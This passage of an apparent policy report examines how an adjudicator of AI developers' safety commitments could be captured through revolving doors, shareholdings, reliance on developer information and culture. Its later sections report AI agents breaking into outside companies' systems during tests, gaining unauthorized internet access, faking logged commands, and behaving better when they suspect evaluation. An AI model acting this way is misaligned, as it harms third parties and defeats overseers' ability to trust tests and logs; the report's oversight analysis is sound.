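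Bank supervision shows a similar pattern. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 34,000 online résumés of people who had worked for US banking regulators. More of them moved to the private sector when enforcement was harsh, the opposite of what we would expect if supervisors won jobs by being lenient. The researchers think this fits "regulatory schooling", in which people learn complicated rules in government and then use that knowledge to get jobs at banks. This would give regulators a reason to make rules needlessly complex. An adjudicator with the same motive might favor complicated readings of safety frameworks that only an insider could explain.

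These figures cover worker flows across whole states and years, so they cannot rule out favors by individual supervisors. A crackdown could lead banks to hire more former supervisors of every kind, including some who had been lenient. Lucca and colleagues concede that their test is "admittedly naïve to some extent".

### Favors for one future employer

The US patent office has much better data for detecting favors. It sends each application to a specialist unit, which assigns it more or less at random to an examiner. Most inventors apply through law firms, and those firms hire many examiners. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) matched about a million decisions to the examiners who made them and the firms that later hired them.

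Examiners approved applications from their future employers at a rate 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher than those from other firms, when the average approval rate was 63 percent. The gap remained in comparisons of each examiner's decisions about the future employer and about other firms, so general leniency among departing examiners can't explain it.

The quality of a firm's applications probably doesn't fully explain why examiners favored the firm and later joined it. Examiners were also more generous to firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer, by about 5 points in one of the stricter comparisons, although those firms never hired them. Examiners who later joined firms favored those near the colleges they had attended, where they tended to look for work, while examiners who stayed at the patent office did not. The favoritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many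 examiners. Other patents cited the favored patents 21 to 27 percent less often, which suggests that the examiners had let weaker applications through.

Tabakovic and Wollmann do not think any of this requires an explicit deal. The cover sheet of each decision names the examiner and the firm, so each side can identify and remember the other.

Credit rating agencies resemble AI verifiers more closely because they are private bodies that judge the firms that pay them. Using other agencies' ratings as a benchmark, Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016) that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before switching jobs. They found no evidence that the analysts inflated other firms' ratings. The inflation was modest, at roughly 10 percent of a standard deviation according to Tabakovic and Wollmann.

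Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, found both skill and favoritism among analysts at the rating agency Moody's. She linked 245 analysts to 24,406 ratings of complex securities issued between 2000 and 2009. More than a quarter of the analysts later joined prestigious investment banks that had sold such securities. A separate team at Moody's corrected ratings after they were issued, so Kempf could measure each analyst's accuracy in a way the analyst did not control.

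Analysts whose accuracy was one standard deviation higher were 5.5 percentage points, or 78 percent, more likely to get jobs at these banks. The prospect of a job also seems to have made analysts work harder. When their chance of being hired rose by one standard deviation, their accuracy improved by 38 to 44 percent. General optimism did not help an analyst find work, but optimism about a particular bank's securities raised the chance of a job there. ProMarket's *Revolving Doors in the Private Sector*, describing an earlier version of the study, reported that analysts' ratings of their future employers worsened in their last year at Moody's.

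### Why both results can be true

An official can be tougher than average and still favor one firm. Suppose she decides 100 breach cases, 10 of which involve the developer she hopes to join. She finds a breach in 60 percent of the other 90 cases but in only 30 percent of those 10. That makes 57 findings, while colleagues with similar cases average 50. A study of average toughness would conclude that ambition had made her stricter. To detect the favoritism, a study would have to look separately at her decisions about the developer she hopes to join, where she was half as likely to find a breach.

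The two kinds of study also cover different employers. A defense firm suffers little when a client is heavily fined, but a rejected patent application is a failure for the law firm that filed it. Officials who want to join a defense firm can therefore impress it by treating its clients harshly, while examiners who want to join a patent firm please it by granting its applications.

A newer study suggests that even at the SEC, the prospect of outside jobs may have held enforcement back. US law bars senior federal employees above a salary threshold ($172,400 in 2021) from contacting their old agency about its business for one year after they leave. The SEC was exempt until 2013, and the rule began to apply there in 2014. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs*, found that SEC attorneys above the threshold then increased their enforcement activity.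 The rule made these attorneys less attractive to outside employers without changing their skills, so its effect is better evidence about motive than comparing people who leave with people who stay.

This finding need not contradict the earlier SEC study. deHaan and his colleagues measured how hard lawyers pressed cases the agency had already filed, while Kalmenovitz and his colleagues measured how much enforcement took place. The same lawyers could bring too few cases and still fight hard in the ones they brought.

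### Old employers and old colleagues

There is much less evidence about people who arrive from industry. In a smaller sample of 195 lawyer-case pairings, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who had not. But those lawyers were not judging their former employers, so the result is little evidence about loyalty to a particular company. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, called the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive. According to a related article, they were concerned instead about the cultural biases of the heads of SEC divisions, which can have an influence even when nobody wants a job.

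The people who best understand an AI developer's tests are those who have run them. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, previously worked at OpenAI. Former employees will often be loyal to the developer, but they can also be unusually critical, particularly if they left over a disagreement about safety. A developer might have as much reason to object to a critical judge as the public would have to object to a loyal one.

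A developer can also benefit by hiring people the adjudicator already knows. Chicago Booth Review's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?* reports that over five years, former SEC staff filed 789 notices that they planned to represent outside companies before the agency, sometimes within days of leaving. More than half of the notices came from people who had worked in the agency's enforcement division. The counts don't measure whether hiring former staff helped the companies.

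There is some evidence that the revolving door can weaken enforcement. According to *Revolving Regulators*, a report by the watchdog group POGO, the SEC's inspector general identified cases in which the revolving door appeared to have helped stave off enforcement or oversight, including some involving the bank Bear Stearns and the Stanford Ponzi scheme. deHaan and his colleagues found weaker results on some measures among SEC lawyers who later joined firms with many former SEC staff. That could reflect the influence of former colleagues, or such firms may value connections and so attract lawyers who are less interested in showing their skill at trial.

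### Judges who are also advocates

In some fields, people can switch sides without changing jobs. In international investment arbitration, which settles disputes between foreign investors and governments, a lawyer can be an arbitrator in one case while representing a client in another. Critics call this double hatting. In *The Ethics and Empirics of Double Hatting* (2017), Langford, Behn and Lie found that 47 percent of the 1,077 cases they counted had at least one arbitrator who was acting as counsel elsewhere at the same time.

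The danger is that an arbitrator who also works as counsel can write a ruling that helps a client in another case. Ghana challenged the arbitrator Emmanuel Gaillard because he was representing a client in a second case that raised similar legal issues. A Dutch court told him to choose between the roles, and he gave up the work as counsel. *Revolving Door in International Investment Arbitration*, a companion article by Langford and others, also speculates that counsel may nominate arbitrators who will nominate them in return when their roles are reversed.

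A technical expert on a breach panel could have the same conflict. Suppose she advises one developer on its safety framework while judging whether another has broken a promise about "significant autonomy". A narrow reading of the phrase would protect her client, even though her client is not a party to the case.

Defenders of double hatting say that few people are qualified to be arbitrators. Langford and colleagues reply that this was true only in the 1990s, and that more than 600 people have served since. They also found that experienced arbitrators, not newcomers building a practice, do most of the double hatting. They estimate that if 10 to 15 of them stopped, the number of affected cases would fall sharply. The defense is stronger in AI for now, because the supply of qualified people is closer to what it was in investment arbitration in the 1990s. A ban on advising developers while judging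 them might leave a panel short of experts at first, but it would also encourage some of those experts to make judging their main work.

### Few employers and very large salaries

The rewards for pleasing a future employer are much greater in AI than for patent examiners. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann, examiners with two years' experience earn roughly $75,000 to $104,000 a year, and those with a law degree can start at up to $160,000 in private practice. Senior technical staff at frontier AI developers commonly earn several times a top government salary, much of it in shares.

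Suppose an evaluator earns $180,000 a year and a developer would pay her $1.2 million. Over four years, the developer's job would pay about $4.1 million more. If clearing the developer in one doubtful case raises her chance of getting that job by 5 percentage points, doing so is worth about $204,000 to her in expected pay, which is more than her annual salary. For an examiner who would gain $60,000 a year by moving, the same 5 points would be worth $12,000.

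The number of possible employers also matters. An SEC lawyer can choose among many law firms, so being severe with one company does little harm to her job prospects. An AI evaluator may have only five or six serious prospects, all of them companies she judges. Patent examiners extended some of their leniency to nearby firms that might have hired them. If AI evaluators did the same, their leniency could affect nearly every case they decided, because nearly all of them would involve a possible employer. In the earlier example, an official who would happily join any of the developers might find a breach in 30 of 100 cases instead of 57.

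But developers also employ large safety teams and have good reason to hire people who can find faults in a model. Kempf's results suggest that accuracy helps a career more reliably than generosity. An evaluator who exposes one developer's missing safeguard might even improve her prospects at the others. The temptation to be lenient is therefore greatest in doubtful cases, where a favorable reading pleases the developer without making the evaluator look incompetent.

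The revolving door may affect lawyers and technical staff differently. A lawyer who brings a breach case for the attorney general will probably go on to a law firm, so her incentives resemble those of lawyers at the SEC and may encourage her to be tough. The engineer who tells her whether the model had long-range autonomy is more likely to join a developer. If the engineer's advice favors the developer, even a tough lawyer may never learn that she had a case.

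### Who has moved

People already move often between AI developers and the groups that write about governing them. The November report on SB 53 by Ziosi and others notes where some of its contributors went after finishing their work. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the legal scholar who wrote about tobacco regulation as a victory over industry, moved from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to Anthropic. Dean Ball, who proposed the system of competing private verifiers, moved from the Foundation for American Innovation to OpenAI. Michael Chen moved from the University of Oxford to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports under SB 53.

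The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, in the autumn of 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he said he would help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. Open Philanthropy has since become Coefficient Giving, and two contributors to the SB 53 report now work there.

*What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026) calls the revolving door "another tool in the AI industry's toolbox" for getting lax regulation and lucrative contracts. Dardari writes for the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against such hiring.

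Moving to a developer does not prove capture. None of these people had the power to declare a developer in breach, so they left no rulings to check for favors. Carlsmith and Ball may have joined developers because they thought they could do more good there, and the developers may have wanted capable people. But even if an official did nothing wrong before leaving, the new employer may gain a well-connected advocate, whose influence would show up only in the decisions of the colleagues who stayed behind.

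### Do waiting periods work?

The usual remedy is a cooling-off period after officials leave office, during which they may not take certain jobs or contact former colleagues. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) found that such laws cut the share of US state legislators who registered as lobbyists within a year of leaving office by 64 percent, from a base of 6.1 percent.

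It is harder to establish whether these restrictions improve decisions. In recent work, Giulia Brancaccio and Karam Kang found that restrictions on officials involved in municipal bonds led to simpler bonds, a sign that the banks selling them had less influence. An earlier study of utility regulation found little effect on electricity prices.

Officials can also avoid the rules. Kalmenovitz and colleagues examined the payroll records of 22 million federal employees and found that, in 33 agencies, salaries bunched just below the threshold for the one-year restriction. Staff there gave up an average of $6,400 in pay to stay under it. The restriction itself is narrow. When the SEC's enforcement chief, Robert Khuzami, joined a law firm, he could not appear before the agency for a year, but POGO pointed out in *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* that he might still give valuable advice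 behind the scenes.

For an AI evaluator, a one-year ban would remove a quarter of the four-year gain in the example above. Clearing the developer in a doubtful case would still be worth about $153,000 to her. The ban would be more effective if developers were unwilling to wait, which is plausible in a field where technical knowledge goes out of date within months. But the ban would then also be a greater sacrifice for anyone considering a job as an evaluator.

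Kempf asks policymakers to weigh a broad ban against a narrower rule that would only stop analysts from joining firms they had recently rated. The narrower rule would preserve more of the reward for skill. It would work less well with five developers than with hundreds of issuers, because an evaluator who judged a different developer each year would soon be barred from most of the industry. It would also leave evaluators some incentive to be lenient, because a favor to one developer could please another that prefers lenient readings.

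### The price in expertise

Restricting the jobs officials can take after leaving office can keep good people out of public service. Law and Long (2011) compared state utility commissioners and found that those in states with revolving-door laws had less expertise and served shorter terms. The states may have differed in other ways, so the laws may not be the cause.

Fisman and his colleagues had stronger evidence because they could follow states before and after a law passed. The number of new candidates for state legislatures fell by about 15 percent, most steeply among moderates and independents. Their explanation is that people with strong political convictions run for office whatever happens to their later careers. The researchers found no clear effect on candidates' quality. In *Jumping Without Parachutes*, Gamalerio and Trombetta (2025) found that restrictions in Italy mainly discourage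 less qualified politicians. Fisman and his colleagues suggest that the Italian jobs at stake, often in state-owned companies, are a fallback for people with few other options, while American lobbying firms want the most capable.

AI developers are much more like the American lobbying firms. With a strict ban, an adjudicator might therefore lose some of its best candidates, and the people who still applied would tend to hold strong views about AI. An office staffed by convinced critics might miss fewer breaches but make more false findings, and developers would quickly say so on appeal.

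Better supervision may reduce leniency more than longer post-employment restrictions. In a model based on their federal data, Kalmenovitz and his colleagues estimated that extending the restriction to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5 percent and the supply of recruits by 0.13 percent. Doubling the chance of catching lenient officials would cut leniency by 50 percent and recruits by 4.1 percent. Supervision would therefore remove about three times as much leniency per recruit lost as the longer restriction. These figures are rough. On ProMarket, the researchers estimated that abolishing the restriction would raise leniency by 1.7 percent, while Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, a summary of the same research, puts the increase at almost 3 percent.

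Restrictions could also vary with the job. Asaf Eckstein, Ziv Granov and Ariel Shillo looked at 6,430 directors and executives of large US companies and found that 495 had worked in government, including 65 at the Federal Reserve but only 13 at the SEC. In *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), they argue that rules should differ by agency and by the role a person takes afterwards. They also consider seniority relevant, but rank is a poor guide to who can do a favor. The patent examiners who favored future employers were mostly junior, and their busy supervisors approved most of their decisions. For a breach adjudicator, the strictest rules should apply to anyone who can close a complaint or decide what the test results mean, regardless of salary.

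### Shares and recusal

An adjudicator who used to work for a developer may still own shares in it. Suppose an official holds $3 million in one developer's shares. If a breach finding lowered their value by 2 percent, she would lose $60,000. Recusing herself from her former employer's cases would remove that conflict. But a finding against a rival might raise the value of her shares by 0.5 percent, earning her $15,000. Because the industry has so few competitors, she would have a financial stake in almost every case.

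Adjudicators would therefore do better to sell their shares than to step aside case by case. Selling can be difficult because private companies often control when shareholders may sell and to whom. Recruits may also forfeit unvested shares. A government could make selling less costly by deferring tax on the sale, as the United States does for many federal officials who have to sell. It could also give officials a fixed period to sell, during which they work on no cases.

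Recusal is still useful for personal loyalties, which selling shares doesn't remove. An office might have eight technical experts, two from each of three developers and two from universities. If they stay out of cases about their former employers, six can work on each case. If they also stay out of cases about their former employers' competitors, only the two academics can work on a case against any of the three developers. This wider rule is much less necessary if the experts sell their shares.

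Recusal does less to address conflicts of interest from future jobs. A rule that applies once an official starts discussing a job with a developer would miss an official who, like the hypothetical Cole, only hopes for an offer. An office could instead let people with recent ties to the developer explain the logs and have someone without such ties make the finding, but that person would have to judge whether the explanation was complete.

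## Dependence on the developer's information

Informational dependence means relying on the overseen firm for the facts, access or expertise needed to judge it. Even an adjudicator who owns no shares in any developer and does not want to work for one has to find out what happened inside a company that holds most of the evidence and employs most of the people who can explain it. This dependence can cause adjudicators to miss breaches even when everyone involved is honest, so rules against favors do little to prevent it.

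### Too few facts, too many, or too hard to understand

Sometimes the adjudicator never gets the facts, as when the hypothetical Burke cleared a developer without seeing its test logs. The developer might have hidden the logs, deleted them on a routine schedule, or never run the test that would have exposed the breach.

A firm can also supply too much information. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner used "information capture" to mean gaining control of regulatory decisions through excessive information and the work of processing it. She argued that US administrative law encourages this because courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a significant comment. The agency therefore has to deal with whatever companies send, and companies have little reason to be brief. Public interest groups lack the resources to keep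 up, and many drop out. Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters reported in *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011) that before the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed rules on toxic air pollution, industry had about 170 times as many informal contacts with it as public interest groups did.

Suppose a file of 100,000 documents includes five that each prove a breach, and the adjudicator's staff have time to read 10,000 chosen at random. They have about a 41 percent chance of seeing at least one of the five. If the developer adds 100,000 irrelevant documents, the chance falls to 23 percent. This can happen even if the developer hides nothing and is trying to cooperate.

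The evidence that AI companies flood regulators with information is weak, at least for public comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 US federal dockets about AI. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as comments from businesses. It found little support for the idea that public comments alone serve as a means of information capture. But citations don't measure how much work a comment creates for an agency. Also, anyone can submit a comment, whereas the most important evidence in a breach case is the accused company's own records, which universities can't cite.

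Even a complete and manageable file is of limited use if only the developer's staff understand it. McCarty's *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (2013) models regulators who need an industry's specialized information. The regulator can try to build its own expertise, but in a highly technical field much of that expertise is in the industry. As the subject becomes more complex, the regulator gains more by deferring to the firm, and its policy comes closer to what the firm wants.

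An example with invented numbers shows why an honest adjudicator might defer to a developer. The developer promises extra safeguards for any model that can work alone for more than 8 hours. It underestimates that ability by up to 3 hours. The adjudicator's staff are unbiased, but their estimates are typically 5 hours too high or too low, so deferring to the developer gives the smaller error. However, if a model can work alone for 10 hours and the developer reports 7, an adjudicator that defers will miss a breach. Adding 3 hours to every developer's estimate would catch this breach, but it would also produce false findings against developers whose estimates were right. The adjudicator would have much less reason to defer if its staff were typically off by only 1 hour.

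### What Boeing's regulator did not know

All three problems affected the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. One of the aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled.

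US law allows the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own employees. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated to Boeing 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX.

Boeing originally designed MCAS to act only in unusual high-speed maneuvers and to move the horizontal stabilizer, part of the tail, by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. According to the inspector general, Boeing did not submit certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements said they did not. The same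 month, Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a company simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee's final report (2020) found that Boeing had not told the FAA about this result, although some Boeing employees authorized to act for the agency knew.

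The official inquiries disagreed about how far the certification system was at fault. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently, partly because Boeing's certification documents had not treated MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The House committee blamed a "culture of concealment" at Boeing as well as weaknesses in the FAA's oversight. But a special committee that advised the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its established process and that delegation was basically sound.

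In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Only one of them stood trial, and a jury acquitted him after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him too. But deception doesn't explain why the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change when its certification engineers did not. The FAA could have demanded almost any document from Boeing, but the certification engineers didn't know there was a change to ask about.

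### How the 2026 break-ins came to light

An AI developer typically writes its own commitment, runs most of the tests and keeps the logs. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI was also the main authority on what its own wording meant. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that companies decide whether to give outside evaluators access, and that they grant it one release at a time under a non-disclosure agreement.

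In 2026, models from four developers broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The way these cases became public suggests that an adjudicator would miss a lot by waiting for developers to report.

OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate its agents. The company connected them to the breach on July 20 and told the public on July 21.

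OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining unauthorized internet access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5 responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI fixed some of the weaknesses and resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later, before the leaders responsible for incident response had grasped the significance of the message board.

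OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases, the earliest from April. Anthropic reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed. The search missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found in August while assembling transcripts for METR.

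Meta's case followed on August 5. The Information labeled its report, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, an exclusive, which suggests that the story came out through the press. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed the incidents at Meta and Anthropic to configuration errors, whereas OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown vulnerability. Fortune (2026) reported that a Meta spokesperson had promised a full retrospective.

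Google's case took the longest to become public after the developer was told about it. Its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May, during a test by the evaluation firm Irregular. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) quotes Irregular as saying that all the relevant labs had been notified by late July. Google said it had made sure the three companies knew, but the public found out only when the Wall Street Journal reported it on September 18.

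The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a case of its own, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions online.

| Case | Who found it | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | The victim, then OpenAI | Hugging Face's announcement on July 16, OpenAI's on July 21 |
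| Anthropic, first three | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Company post, July 30 |
| UK test of Mythos 5 | The institute running the test | Institute's report, August 4 |
| Meta | Testing firm says labs had notice by late July | Press report and company statement, August 5 |
| Anthropic, fourth | Anthropic, preparing files for METR | Company post, September |
| Google | Testing firm says labs had notice by late July | Press report, September 18 |

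Many of these disclosures seem to trace back to Hugging Face. It noticed an intruder, OpenAI then disclosed its role, and Anthropic checked its own logs and alerted Irregular because of what it found. OpenAI's alert on July 19 came from its own systems, so the company might have discovered its part anyway. But the victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and nobody knows how long those cases would have gone unnoticed in the logs.

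On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose such hacks, The Next Web reported. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal disclosure obligations as well as standards for testing and containment. A disclosure law would probably have made Google's case public sooner. It would have helped less with Anthropic's January case, because Anthropic could not have reported the incident before noticing it.

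### Six days inside OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine what its agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) described the terms in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The investigation covered seven agreed questions, including one added at OpenAI's request. It did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and an adjudicator would probably need to know both. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, although the researchers said it had cut nothing else important to their conclusions.

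After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved. This was a sensible way to handle a dangerous model, but it meant the researchers could not question their most important source of information.

OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much larger set, and they substantially revised their report. An adjudicator who had accepted the first batch would have understood the case much less well, even though OpenAI was cooperating.

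Wagner's problem arose with the larger set, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word). Even if each were only one million tokens long, one person reading full time would need more than 30 years to read them all. So the researchers gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

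METR took no payment from OpenAI, but the researchers accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected some judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. An adjudicator with subpoena power would have less reason to worry about future invitations, but might get less help from the company's engineers.

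Anthropic's account of its break-ins changed as it learned more. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its models had said they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger clues that the internet was real, and the model had mostly kept attacking. Anthropic then attributed the behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness, and said it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed. If a safety commitment had depended on whether the model was misaligned, an adjudicator relying on the July account could have cleared Anthropic in good faith, and could not have run the later experiments itself without access to the model.

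### Models that suspect a test

An adjudicator that tested the model independently would rely less on the developer's account, but the results may still mislead. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside evaluators can no longer rely on asking a model questions and reading its answers, because models increasingly recognize tests and may behave better during them.

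In an experiment with OpenAI, Apollo removed the passages in which the o3 model reasoned that it might be in a test. The rate of covert actions, in which the model secretly broke its instructions, rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. Suppose a framework required extra safeguards for any model with a rate above 20 percent. An adjudicator running the ordinary test would find that o3 did not require them, while one who could edit the model's reasoning would find that the developer should have added them.

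A model's reasoning does not always reveal that it suspects it is being tested. Apollo cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found signs of unspoken test awareness in the model's internal activity in 6.5 percent of cases, while the model mentioned it in 0.8 percent. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to see raw reasoning and internal activity, and to have the same access as a company's own testers unless the company can show that the outside evaluators don't need it. Apollo tests models for the leading developers, so it would benefit from such a rule, but the experiments support its argument.

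Apollo Research notes that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all speculated during evaluations that they were being tested. Using another method, which puts a model's internal activity into words, Anthropic found signs of test awareness 16 percent of the time, although the model never mentioned it. Suspecting a test does not necessarily change a model's behavior or improve it. Mythos 5, for example, attacked real systems while insisting they were simulated. But when models often suspect a test, good results are harder to interpret.

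An AI model's ability to recognize tests also weakens one of the best safeguards from the Gujarat pollution experiment, which was to have independent staff repeat the auditors' measurements. If a model, unlike a chimney, behaves better whenever it suspects a test, the developer and the adjudicator can both test it honestly, get matching results and both be wrong.

### What to infer from silence

An adjudicator who cannot get the logs has to decide what their absence means. Suppose one developer in five is in breach, and all of those withhold their logs. Of the developers that kept their promises, 30 percent cannot release theirs, perhaps because the logs contain customers' data or details that would help attackers. Among 100 developers, 20 guilty and 24 innocent ones stay silent, and the other 56 release their logs and clear themselves. The probability that a silent developer is in breach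 is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.2 / 0.44 ≈ 45%.

| Rule | Missed breaches | False breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the silent | 20 | 0 |
| Treat silence as proof of breach | 0 | 24 |

If missing a breach and wrongly finding one are equally harmful, clearing developers that stay silent is slightly better. Treating silence as proof of a breach (an adverse inference) becomes better once a missed breach is more than 1.2 times as harmful as a false finding.

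The choice of rule also affects how developers behave. Suppose each has posted a $100 million bond. If the adjudicator clears developers that withhold their logs, a developer can break its promise, withhold the logs and keep its bond. Under an adverse inference, breaking the promise costs the developer $100 million, while keeping it costs an expected $30 million because the developer may be unable to release its logs. Complying therefore saves it an expected $70 million, whereas under the lenient rule the bond gives it no reason to comply.

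The obvious objection is that 24 of the 44 findings would be wrong. Those developers would lose $100 million each for protecting customers' data or keeping dangerous details secret, and newer firms with poor record-keeping might suffer most. US federal courts are cautious for similar reasons. When a party loses electronic evidence, the judge can tell a jury to presume the evidence was unfavorable to that party only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. But the developer may also hold the evidence of its intent.

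A confidential inspection would remove much of the unfairness by letting most innocent developers show their logs privately. If only 10 percent still could not, false findings would fall from 24 to 8. A developer that stayed silent would then have a 71 percent probability of being in breach, and the incentive to comply would rise to $90 million.

The adjudicator should also require developers to keep their logs before any dispute arises. In an August letter from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material about the Hugging Face attack and warned of sanctions if it did not. Most of the categories began with "all materials relating in any way to". Such breadth helps prevent deletion, but a demand to hand over everything in those categories could give investigators more material than they can review.

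Even logs that a developer preserves in good faith may be unreliable. Tirole's collusion model assumes hard evidence that nobody can forge. Wijk and colleagues found that in more than 7 percent of the transcripts they reviewed, OpenAI's agents had run one command but made it look as if they had run another. The fakes they found were small tests and easy to spot. But if models get better at faking commands, a developer could unknowingly hand over false logs, and a gap in the logs would be weaker evidence of the company's guilt.

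### Access, staff and insiders

After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress tried to reduce the FAA's dependence on Boeing. A 2020 law required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, gave the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and protected manufacturers' employees who report problems. A body that judges AI developers' safety commitments could use versions of all three measures.

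Guaranteed access would stop developers from deciding which questions outsiders may ask. It should cover models as well as documents. If a model is involved in an incident, the adjudicator should have access to a sealed copy that it could test under secure conditions. Keeping the copy would create a security risk because it would attract spies. Access alone would not have been enough for the FAA, whose engineers did not know what to ask Boeing for.

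With its own technical staff, the adjudicator could ask better questions and notice incomplete answers. A government can build such a team, as the UK did with its AI Security Institute, but it is expensive. OpenAI donated $400,000 of computing for a six-day investigation, an amount equal to 40 percent of California's maximum penalty for one violation. An attorney general's office that paid for such computing itself might spend more on a case than it could recover, but accepting it free from the developer would make the office dependent on the developer for computing as well as information. Several states could share a technical team, which would spread the cost and give its staff more cases to learn from.

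Whistleblowers are much cheaper, and they can tell an adjudicator where to look. In 2015 a Boeing employee asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, the kind of failure that later occurred in both crashes. The question stayed inside the company, but if it had reached the FAA's certification engineers, they would have known what to investigate. In the earlier example of 100,000 documents, a tip that identified the right 10,000 would raise the chance of finding the proof from 41 percent to near certainty.

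SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They would probably not cover someone at an outside testing firm such as Irregular, who might know about break-ins at several developers. Extending protection to contractors would be an easy improvement. But insiders can report only what they recognize as a problem, and the OpenAI staff who traced the June alarm to a cybersecurity test saw no need to stop the test. The adjudicator would have to inspect some logs at random to find breaches that nobody inside has recognized.

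## Cultural capture through identity, status and relationships

An adjudicator who has seen all the logs still has to decide whose explanation of them to believe. People tend to trust those they resemble, admire or know. Cultural capture works through this tendency, which can favor a developer even if the developer hides nothing and offers nobody a job.

In his influential *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) tries to explain why US regulators gave banks so much of what they wanted in the two decades before the crisis. In one of his examples, Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank in 1992 over late fees on her credit card. While the case was in progress, the bank's federal supervisor proposed a regulation that classified late fees as interest, which freed Citibank from California's rules. The Supreme Court deferred to the supervisor and ruled for the bank. Kwak thinks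 it would be hard to prove that this was capture, because the supervisor could plausibly argue that sparing banks fifty different sets of fee rules would make credit cheaper. He asks why regulators so often found the banks' arguments more convincing than their opponents'.

### Why the messenger matters

Kwak's answer is that regulators more readily adopt the positions of people they identify with, look up to or know personally.

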